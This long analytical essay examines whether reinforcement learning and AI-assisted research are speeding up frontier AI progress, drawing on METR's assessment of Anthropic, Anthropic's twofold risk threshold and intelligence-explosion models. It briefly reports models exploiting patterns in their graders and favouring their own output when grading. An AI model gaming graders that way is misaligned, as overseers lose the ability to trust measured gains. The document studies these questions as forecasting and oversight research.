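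But nobody has shown publicly that AI can do this well enough without people. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, warns that the less independent the rewards are of the model being trained, the more the measured gains depend on patterns in the grader that the model can exploit. If similar models write the task, attempt it and grade it, all three may make the same mistake. A grader that runs code or checks a proof is much safer because its result doesn't depend on another model's judgment.

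### From checkable tasks to judgment

AI progress on tasks with checkable answers was very fast in 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and helped solve long-open problems in mathematics, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. In coding, writers at Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, tested the model on practical tasks using more than 20 billion tokens and described it as a fully capable AI engineer. Their assessment is subjective, but the mathematics results alone make it hard to believe that progress on checkable tasks has stalled.

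Models did less well in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), in which Epoch AI tested six of them on its own staff's work. Epoch AI graded the results by hand, and no model met the standard expected of an employee on any task. Measured against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's capabilities index. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble telling which findings mattered. The best result was in analyzing a data center, where two Claude models did as well as a contractor.

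This comparison shows that two models can be equally good at benchmarks but differ widely at real work. Models showed a similar weakness in the test of inventing a training method, where they recovered only a small part of the human method's gain. The comparison doesn't show that progress on open-ended work has stopped, because it covers models at one moment, and 82% of an employee's standard is a high score for work with no answer key.

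Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has some benefits for other tasks. The survey cites experiments in which reinforcement learning on math preserved or improved several unrelated abilities more reliably than training on worked examples did. It also cites evidence that the resulting reasoning helps much less with general questions than with checkable ones.

Companies could train models directly on open-ended work if they had good graders for it. Fixed rules can't grade a complex task well, and models tend to exploit graders that are themselves models, as *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) notes. In Epoch AI's test, the models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a company that used them as graders might reinforce the habits it wanted to remove.

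A company can partly check a model's research judgment by running the experiments the model proposes and seeing whether they work, but this takes a lot of compute. If each experiment takes 100 chip-hours, the 100,000 chip-hours that DeepSeek used for 5.3 million attempts would be enough to test only 1,000 proposals. This may be the most important bottleneck in training AI to do AI research, because research judgment is the skill that would save the most compute, and it also takes the most compute to teach.

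### What the companies' own data show

The best evidence for how much reinforcement learning has already achieved comes from the companies. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's pretraining losses, and Kaplan replied with Anthropic's. Loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, so if two models have the same loss but different capabilities, something after pretraining probably made most of the difference. Kaplan compared losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index. The last column shows public scores from Epoch AI:

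| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Public index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 to 130 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |

(Each company measures loss on its own data, so only losses from the same company are comparable. Epoch AI lists Claude 3.6 Sonnet as the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.)

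GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores about 18 points higher on the public index. If five points correspond to a doubling in the length of software tasks a model can complete, o3 can complete tasks about 13 times as long as GPT-4o can. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores about 10 points lower. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining.

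Reinforcement learning isn't the only cause of these gains. The reasoning models also think for much longer before they answer. Epoch AI, for instance, allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64,000 tokens of thinking when scoring it. Training made that thinking useful, but the table doesn't separate the two effects. Companies also change other parts of post-training between models.

These gains also don't show how much compute further gains will take, because o1 and o3 came early in a one-time increase in reinforcement learning's share of compute.

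Anthropic's newer models are better evidence, because they came after most of that growth. Between Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in August, the loss barely moved, from 0.250 to 0.248, but the AECI score rose from 169.9 to 174.6. The small change in loss probably explains little of this rise. By November, Anthropic's best internal model had a loss of 0.225 and a score of 186.3. Even if lower loss caused all of the improvement after August, a drop of 0.002 would explain only about one point of the earlier 4.7-point rise.

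Training after pretraining was therefore still producing large gains in mid-2026. The rise from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 took about two months, while the 10.5-point rise from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet took eight. But Anthropic had far more compute in 2026, so each chip-hour may have produced a smaller gain than before. Outsiders can't check this unless Anthropic publishes how much compute it used for reinforcement learning on each model.

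Pretraining has also started to improve quickly again. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. The test data are from OpenAI's own codebase, and OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small. According to 机器之心, METR also found that scores on the capabilities index have sped up much less, so a given drop in loss doesn't always bring the same gain in capability.

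Better pretraining makes the returns to reinforcement learning harder to measure, but it should also increase them, as it did in the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues. A stronger base model solves more of the hard tasks at least occasionally, so training has more successes to reinforce.

### Which limits research can move

Returns to reinforcement learning clearly diminish when a company keeps the same base model, tasks and training method. Research can make each chip-hour more productive, but it can't repeat the one-time gain from giving reinforcement learning a larger share of compute.

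Choosing better tasks is one way to get more from the same compute. When a model solves a set of problems 1% of the time, about 85% of its groups of 16 attempts contain no successes, so it learns nothing from them. If a company replaced those problems with ones of the right difficulty, every group could be useful, nearly seven times as many as before. The company can make that gain only once on the same model. The new tasks will be too easy for the next model, so the company has to keep replacing them to avoid falling back. AI agents are well suited to this work when the answers can be checked.

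AI systems are less able to help with tasks that need judgment, because someone first has to define good work well enough to reward it. People's time will limit how much training is possible if they have to grade every attempt, and compute will limit it if grading requires running experiments. This training would need much less compute if small experiments reliably predicted the results of large ones, but so far researchers have shown that they do only for narrow questions, such as where to put a normalization layer.

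## Is frontier progress speeding up, and is AI the cause?

Frontier progress has sped up at least once and probably twice. The first speedup came in 2024, before AI did much AI research, so AI tools can't have caused it. The second began in late 2025 and is best documented at Anthropic, whose models have probably improved at 1.4 to 2 times their earlier pace since then. AI probably caused a large part of this second speedup, but its share depends on how quickly Anthropic's R&D compute grew, which outsiders know only roughly.

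### The first acceleration

Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began growing 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024. That last figure depends on the version of the test. After METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, which is twice as fast on a logarithmic scale.

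Noisy data can seem to bend even when the underlying trend is straight. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for this by fitting eight curves to the early data on four measures and checking how well each predicted the following six months. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. On three of the measures (the capabilities index, the time horizon and a combined math score), a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved about 2 to 3 times as fast as other models.

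A change in training methods would produce a pair of straight lines, while a feedback loop strong enough to keep accelerating progress would produce a curve that keeps getting steeper. Several such curves predicted the data almost as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch AI couldn't determine which shape is right.

The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on this kind of work. But only about a year of its data predates reasoning models, so it could easily miss a change.

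The timing makes AI research labor an unlikely cause of the first acceleration, since Anthropic's code output per person stayed flat through 2024. Reasoning models, heavier reinforcement learning and longer thinking all arrived within a few months of each other, and any of them could have raised the pace. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable fraction of compute spending. SemiAnalysis estimates that reinforcement learning has now reached that point, but Anthropic's pace went up.

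### The jump with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* found that the model was further ahead of its predecessor than two months of ordinary progress could explain. This lead has at least four possible explanations.

One possible explanation is chance. Companies release models at irregular intervals, and the models' scores are imprecise. Claude models gained about 12.5 points a year on Epoch AI's index between February 2024 and September 2025. At that rate, eight months of progress is about 8 points. The confidence interval for a single model's score can be nearly that wide. For Gemini 3 Pro, it runs from 151.5 to 158.4.

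Mythos may also just be a larger model. Leaked information placed it in a new tier called Capybara, above Anthropic's Opus models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives a rough guess of 10²⁷ operations for the training run, based on Anthropic's total supply of compute. That would fit the industry's long-run trend but might be above Anthropic's own, in which case progress could slow once its training compute returns to trend. The guess may be too high, as Kaplan said public estimates usually were.

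A third possibility is more reinforcement learning on long tasks that involve tools, which would raise scores most on coding and similar benchmarks. The same post warns that Anthropic may tune its models more heavily for the benchmarks in its internal index, which would make the jump look larger than it would in Epoch AI's independent tests.

The last possibility is that AI had made Anthropic's researchers faster, but this can explain only a small part of the jump. Making eight months of progress in two would mean going four times as fast. In the last quarter of 2025, when Anthropic was probably developing Mythos, its staff merged 2.5 times as much code as they used to. By Kwa's basic formula, that is an uplift of 1.6, which by Greenblatt's formulas makes overall progress 1.2 times as fast. With the code figure for the first quarter of 2026, overall progress would be 1.4 times as fast.

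Revenue growth also seemed to accelerate that spring. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But total revenue could grow faster even if no company's growth rate rose. OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth would speed up as Anthropic's share of the total rose. If one company starts with $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year and 6.4-fold in the third.

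Later models are a better test of whether Mythos was a one-time jump. If it was, scores should have gone back to rising by about 12.5 points a year, or about 2 points every two months. Instead, the score on Anthropic's internal index rose by 4.7 points between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in August, and by another 11.7 points between Fable 5.1 and the company's best internal model in November. The second comparison is a little unfair because it compares an unreleased model with a released one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looks only at public models could still see a one-time jump at Mythos, but argues that the internal models rule this out.

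### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked on it from August 12 to October 29 with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

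METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyze data. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

The team also learned when each model became available to most Anthropic staff. These dates put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones and show when each model could have started to help with research. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR didn't ask for or get a chance to try the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

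METR compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Basis | Pace relative to the earlier period |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's internal index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

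Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the earlier pace, making almost two years' worth of progress in one year. METR limits this conclusion to well-specified tasks, and not everyone on the team agreed with it.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because it covers errors in each model's score, but not the choice of which models to include or how to build the scale. A capability index has no natural unit, so building one requires an assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is spread out. A model that learns to do many of the hardest tasks in a year gains more points if those tasks are assumed to be far apart on the scale than if they are assumed to be close together. Changing this assumption gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

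METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Another possible reason, based on Epoch AI's public scores, is that Anthropic was catching up. In February 2024, its best model was level with the frontier, at 126.6. By early October 2025, the best Claude model scored 146.4 and the best model from any company scored 150.3, so the frontier had risen 1.2 times as fast as Anthropic's best score. Measured against the frontier's pace in that earlier period instead of Anthropic's, METR's 1.9 would be about 1.6.

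A rough check with published scores gives a higher figure. From September 2025 to August 2026, the score of Anthropic's best released model rose from 146.4 to 174.6, or about 31 points a year, which is 2.5 times the old rate. But the check uses only three models, and the last score comes from Anthropic's index while the others come from Epoch AI's, so it supports the direction of METR's finding more than its size.

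### Why METR credits AI

METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80% of it, but calls that figure substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share. METR's main estimate is that progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that increase, AI by itself makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not grow faster than before, so it rules that out as the cause. It thinks other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025, which fits the calculation above for Mythos. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that they now try far more of them.

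METR mostly describes AI that helps people. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottlenecks that might halt the acceleration over the next year.

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR writes that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the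 redactions made them harder to check.

The hidden evidence may not be decisive either. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Still, METR's judgment deserves more weight than an outside guess, because it saw figures for the inputs to Anthropic's research as well as the results. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR pointed out its own conflict of interest, since criticizing the redactions could lose it future access to companies.

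### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Whether the true figure is above or below 2 matters because Anthropic treats a doubling as a warning sign under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of stronger models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes two conditions for this warning sign. Capabilities must be improving, or be about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI doing research, not from more compute or other inputs.

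In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvement.

METR also read a less reassuring private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in it was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a value of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

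In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR disagreed more sharply over the pace of progress than it had in May. At that time it accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's February report but not the argument, partly because Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely.

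Anthropic's other estimates rose during the autumn. Mowshowitz cites a speedup of at least 1.5 from the late September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 from the system card for a Haiku model. In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it, though she works at METR and did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts.

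The public evidence isn't enough to settle the question. METR's main estimate is close enough to 2 that, given ordinary error, the true value could be above or below it, but the estimate that includes all developers is clearly lower. The policy also specifies a comparison with the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. If Anthropic was unusually slow before late 2025, which METR considers possible, the threshold should be higher.

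Even a speedup somewhat below 2 is more than some close observers expected. Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

### OpenAI's trend

If AI is speeding up research, OpenAI should be accelerating too, since its researchers also rely heavily on agents. Its scores on Epoch AI's index through 2025 show a large step with the first reasoning model and slower progress afterwards:

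| Model | Release | Score | Points per year since the previous row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.3 | 2 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 24 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 152.0 | 10 |

Progress seems to have sped up again in 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra scores about the same on the index as Claude Fable 5.2. If Fable 5.2 is at least as good as Fable 5.1, and Anthropic's index still roughly matches the public one, OpenAI has gained at least 22 points in eleven months. That is about 2.5 times its pace in 2025, but only about 1.6 times its average pace from May 2024 to December 2025, a period that includes the jump to o1.

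The match between the two indexes has held for older models but may not hold for these. The calculation suggests that Anthropic isn't the only company speeding up. It also shows how much the answer depends on the baseline, since a company can look as if it has doubled its pace simply because the year before was slow.

### From a doubled pace back to faster researchers

Cotra estimates how much AI must be helping by working backwards from METR's finding to the speed of software progress, and from that to the labor that produced it.

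For the first step, let s be the share of normal progress that comes from software. If the growth of training compute stays the same, overall progress doubles when:

s × software speedup + (1 − s) = 2

The software speedup is then 1 + 1/s, where s is the share of progress that software normally supplies. If that share is two thirds, software has to improve 2.5 times as fast, and if it is half, 3 times as fast. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

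The second step assumes a Cobb-Douglas function in which labor and compute for experiments have equal weight. If compute stays on its old path, research speed scales with the square root of labor, so a 2 to 3 times software speedup requires 4 to 9 times as much serial labor.

The last step adjusts for ideas getting harder to find. A company that has moved faster for several months has also used up the easy improvements faster, so Cotra raises the estimate of today's uplift to perhaps 10, while stressing that it could be much higher or lower.

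That adjustment may be too small. Suppose software efficiency normally grows sixfold a year and now improves 2.5 times as fast. With equal weights on labor and compute, OpenAI's past growth then implies returns to software R&D (r) of about 1.7. At the start, the company needs an uplift of 2.5², or about 6. After three months, its software is one doubling ahead of its old path, and keeping up the pace requires an uplift of about 14. After six months, the required uplift is about 31.

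No one at Anthropic reports anything like 31. The autumn estimate of about 12 came from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. Cotra notes that this is close to the estimate of 10, but the polls are very loose evidence, and the match depends on how long the AI-driven speedup has lasted and how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the speedup has lasted more than a few months, the calculation suggests that ideas are getting harder to find more slowly than past data imply, that progress hasn't really doubled, or that something other than labor also increased.

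### How much of the credit belongs to compute

R&D compute is the obvious other possible cause of the acceleration. Cotra's second step assumes that it stayed on its previous trend, but Tadepalli argued in late November that a company with faster researchers would want more chips for them. Allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%, compared with METR's estimate of 80%.

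The argument uses Greenblatt's formula, with exponents of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for R&D compute, and measures both inputs relative to their old trends. In this formula, the value of one more chip depends only on the ratio of labor to compute. If AI makes researchers K times as productive and nothing else changes, each extra chip becomes more valuable because researchers have more ideas to test. If chips cost the same as before, the company should keep adding them until the ratio returns to its original value, which requires K times as many chips.

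The software speedup is then K^0.55 × K^0.45, or K. A speedup of 2.5 needs an uplift of 2.5 if compute grows with it, compared with 5.3 if compute stays on trend. On a logarithmic scale, labor supplies 55% of the speedup and compute 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% gives AI 44% of the credit and compute 36%, with 20% unexplained, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post.

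The split depends on how far R&D compute has risen above its old trend. For a software speedup of 2.5:

| R&D compute, relative to its old trend | Researcher uplift needed | Labor's share of the speedup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same | 5.3 | 100% |
| 1.5 times | 3.8 | 80% |
| 2 times | 3.0 | 66% |
| 2.5 times | 2.5 | 55% |
| 4 times | 1.7 | 32% |

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but R&D compute, most of which is used for other things, could still have grown faster. METR's interviews give Tadepalli some support. One researcher was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", and another described trying ten ideas at once to see which worked.

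Public spending figures support METR's position. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025. If two thirds of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to R&D, it was spending on R&D at 2.9 times the average 2025 rate. That is almost exactly on trend, because You found that Anthropic's total compute spending was already growing about fourfold a year, or 2.8 times over the nine months between the midpoints of the two periods.

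Total spending then jumped to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, about 1.3 times the trend. If R&D kept its share, this is still below the figure in the table's second row, where labor gets 80% of the credit. The comparison is crude because the press estimates for 2025 and the company's later figures may include different costs. Chip prices also rose in early 2026, so compute probably grew less than spending.

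Anthropic may not have bought more compute because each additional chip would have cost more than the last, whereas Tadepalli's calculation assumes a constant cost. For labor's share to reach 80%, the cost of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling. Rental prices rose by only about 30% in early 2026, which seems far too little to meet that condition. But a company that needs chips this month may be unable to rent enough at the listed price, and may have to divert chips from serving paying customers.

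Tadepalli would be "shocked" if a company like Anthropic were slow to move its compute to where it was most useful. To reach 80%, Anthropic would have to have made less than a third of the ideal adjustment. This is a reasonable argument about what the company should have done, but the spending figures, though rough, are better evidence of what it did.

The exponents matter less than compute growth, unless they are very different from Greenblatt's. If Anthropic had matched its compute to its uplift, labor would need an exponent of about 0.8 to get 80% of the credit. Barlark reports that Tadepalli considers such an extreme ratio implausible because staff cost less than R&D compute, which suggests an exponent below 0.55. With an exponent of one third, labor would get only a third of the credit. But if compute was only 1.3 times its trend, labor would still get more than 80%.

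Part of the dispute is about what counts as caused by AI. Suppose AI raises uplift to 2.5 and Anthropic responds by raising R&D compute to 2.5 times its trend. If two thirds of normal progress comes from software, overall progress doubles. With AI but not the extra chips, progress would be 1.4 times as fast as normal. But Anthropic would have had no reason to buy those chips without AI, so removing AI would remove the whole speedup. METR may have given AI credit for the chips for this reason, which Tadepalli allows as a charitable reading.

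The distinction matters for policy because a cap on R&D compute would remove much of the speedup in this example, but little of it if Anthropic's compute is close to trend. Anthropic could help settle which case applies by publishing its R&D compute for each quarter since 2024. It has described only a single week in July, which can't show a change in growth. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment.

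### Faster at what?

If AI accounts for between 44% (Tadepalli's figure) and 80% (METR's) of an overall speedup of 1.4 to 1.9 times, then AI alone makes progress at Anthropic about 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast. The upper half of that range seems more likely, given the spending figures and the evidence that METR saw. But all these estimates describe progress on tasks with clear answers.

Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found is mostly on measures of programming and mathematics, where software can check the results, and that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much. WeirdML V2, which tests coding, showed no acceleration, which suggests that the speedup may not extend to all coding.

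Benchmarks can also understate progress, because Anthropic's models now get nearly everything right on many of the older tests. METR lists this among the weaknesses of its data. It is therefore unclear whether benchmarks overstate or understate progress on checkable tasks, and for open-ended work there is hardly any trend to measure.

The feedback loop depends on both coding and judgment, since better coding alone doesn't help a company choose its experiments. Epoch AI's test of models on its own staff's work is one of the few that could detect faster progress in judgment, but Epoch would need to grade several generations of models on the same tasks.

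## How far could the feedback go if compute stopped growing?

If AI does all of the research at a company that has stopped adding chips, its models can improve only through better software. If each software improvement also makes the next one arrive sooner, progress accelerates without new chips, which Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion. Chip factories take years to build, so a feedback loop that doesn't need new chips could be much faster than one that does. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that the first AI systems able to automate all of AI development could create dramatically more advanced ones within months.

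The leading AI companies roughly triple or quadruple their compute each year, and no company is working with fixed compute today. Forecasters study the fixed-compute case because it shows what the feedback loop can do on its own. The case could also be close to what happens if the loop is very fast, since the loop might end before many new chips arrived.

### Two runs that start at the same speed

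Suppose two companies have fixed compute, and each takes four months to double its software efficiency the first time. At one company, each doubling takes 12% longer than the last, because better AI can't fully make up for new ideas getting harder to find. At the other, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

| Doublings | Gain in software efficiency | Each takes 12% longer | Each takes the same time | Each takes 10% less time |
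| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 32 times | 25 months | 20 months | 16 months |
| 10 | 1,000 times | 70 months | 40 months | 26 months |
| 20 | 1 million times | 24 years | 80 months | 35 months |
| 30 | 1 billion times | 80 years | 120 months | 38 months |

Progress at the slower company keeps slowing but never stops. At the faster one, the doublings take 4 months, then 3.6, then 3.24 and so on. These times add up to 4 / (1 − 0.9), or 40 months, even if the doublings never end. Software can't improve infinitely in 40 months, so it must hit physical limits before then. Forethought guesses that training could become between a million and 10¹⁶ times as efficient after AI research is fully automated. If nothing slowed the company down beforehand, it would reach the lower figure after about 35 months and the higher one just before month 40. Where the limit lies therefore hardly affects when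 the acceleration ends, but it greatly affects how good the software is by then.

Outsiders probably couldn't tell the two companies apart at first. After a year, software would be about 6.5 times as efficient at one and 10.5 times as efficient at the other. Both figures fall within the range of estimates for how fast software improves today, which runs from twofold to 50-fold a year.

In Forethought's equations, the ratio of each doubling time to the last is:

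ratio = 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here p is how many times the pace of software progress doubles when the company doubles its AI workers. Forethought's r already includes labor's share, so the loop accelerates when r is above 1. With p = 0.3, the fading run corresponds to an r of about 0.65 and the accelerating run to an r of about 2, both of which Forethought considers plausible.

### Forethought's simulation

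The simulation by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought begins when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Compute stays constant from then on, and nobody pauses the work to understand it or make it safe. Each run draws four inputs at random:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial speedup of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
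| Returns to software R&D (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Gain from more parallel workers (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Possible gain in training efficiency before the limit | 10⁶ | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁶ |

The initial speedup is measured against the pace from 2020 to 2024. Surveys of AI researchers implied speedups of 10 to 28 times, and a Cobb-Douglas calculation gave 15 times. Forethought chose a middle value below these, partly because less capable AI would already have found many of the easy improvements.

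The limit on software is the most speculative input. Forethought assumes that the first fully automated researcher takes 10²⁸ operations to train, while a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations over a lifetime of learning. Matching human learning would then make training about 10,000 times as efficient. Forethought guesses that better data and learning algorithms could make it another 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ times as efficient. People, for instance, see very little data for the size of their brains and spend only a small part of their lives studying anything relevant to AI research.

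As software approaches the limit, r falls steadily to zero. Progress starts to slow when r drops below 1. With the middle values, this happens a sixth of the way to the limit, when training is about 70 times as efficient as at the start.

In 57% of runs, the company makes at least three years of AI progress within one year, measured at the recent pace of overall progress, and in 18% it makes at least ten years of progress. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software, so three years of overall progress from software alone requires six years of software progress.

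Much of this result comes from the initial speedup. If the pace never changed after the first day, a company would need an initial speedup of 6 to make three years of progress in one year, and 20 to make ten years of progress. Random draws from Forethought's range exceed 6 about 60% of the time and 20 about 17% of the time, almost matching the simulation's results. Feedback speeds up some runs and slows others, and over a full year the effects roughly cancel.

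Feedback matters more for short bursts. At a constant pace, about 21% of draws would fit three years of progress into four months, and none would fit ten years. With feedback, 41% of simulation runs fit three years of progress into four months, and 12% fit ten years.

Forethought doesn't expect progress to become 30 times as fast without a major new paradigm. This conclusion follows from the assumed limit, which leaves at most about 16 years of progress in any run. Someone who thinks the limit is much further away has no reason to accept the conclusion.

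The simulation leaves out growth in compute, which would add to progress. It also treats full automation as a sudden event. Forethought ran another version that phased in the speedup over five years and raised r and the distance to the limit to match the earlier start. In that version, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%.

### What better software does for research

Forethought counts better research judgment as software progress instead of measuring it separately. If better judgment helps research as much as doubling the number of AI workers, it counts as one doubling of software. This keeps the equations simple but requires a guess about how many extra workers a better researcher is worth. That guess doubled Forethought's estimate of r.

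A more general version of the growth equation makes the guess explicit. Let δ (delta) be the number of times effective research labor doubles when software efficiency doubles, and γ (gamma) the number of times the supply of useful experiments doubles. With a fixed number of chips and a Cobb-Douglas function, growth accelerates if:

λ × [α × δ + (1 − α) × γ] > β

As before, α is labor's share, λ represents the loss from doing more research in parallel, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Better judgment would raise δ. The equation contains no limit on software, but δ should fall as software approaches such a limit.

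Forethought's middle values are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, with δ = 1 and γ = 0. The left side is then 0.30, so the loop accelerates slightly, with each doubling taking about 3% less time than the last. If δ were 0.7, each would take about 3% longer. If δ were 1 and γ were 0.5, because better software also reduced the compute that experiments need, each would take 13% less time.

The value of γ is especially important if labor and compute are strong complements. Fixed compute then puts a ceiling on research speed, but the ceiling rises if better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. Growth at the ceiling accelerates when λ × γ is greater than β, which with these numbers means a γ above about 0.42. If researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed capability, γ could be well above 0.42. If experiments have to stay as large as frontier training runs, γ is close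 to zero and the feedback loop fades.

Nobody has measured δ or γ for AI researchers. Past data can't reveal δ, because until recently better software did little to make researchers more productive.

### Research taste as a separate skill

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has a separate variable for research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In the model, faster coding soon stops helping much when compute is fixed, so most of the gain has to come from making each experiment more valuable.

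In the model, whether improvements in taste alone could make progress accelerate depends on how much more the best researchers get from each experiment than typical researchers do, how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. The AI Futures Project estimated how quickly AI's taste would improve by looking at how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other skills. Taste could easily improve more slowly than those skills, since training it may require expensive experiments.

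If only research taste improves, each doubling of AI's speedup to research takes 20% longer than the last with the middle values. In 38% of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last, and in 17% it takes at most about 70% as long. Forethought put the chance of acceleration at about 60%. The two groups therefore disagree about whether a software-only acceleration is more likely than not, mainly because Forethought extrapolates software efficiency and the other group extrapolates research taste.

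The full model also has a limit on intelligence, and progress slows as AI approaches it, but the limit usually has little effect before AI far surpasses people. Unlike Forethought's simulation, the model lets compute grow, so a feedback loop that would fade with fixed compute can still lead to superintelligence, which the project defines as AI much better than the best people at virtually every cognitive task. With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of its creators, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of fully automated coding, and 43% within three years. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%, because the model leaves out AI's help with making chips and the option of switching to research that needs less compute.

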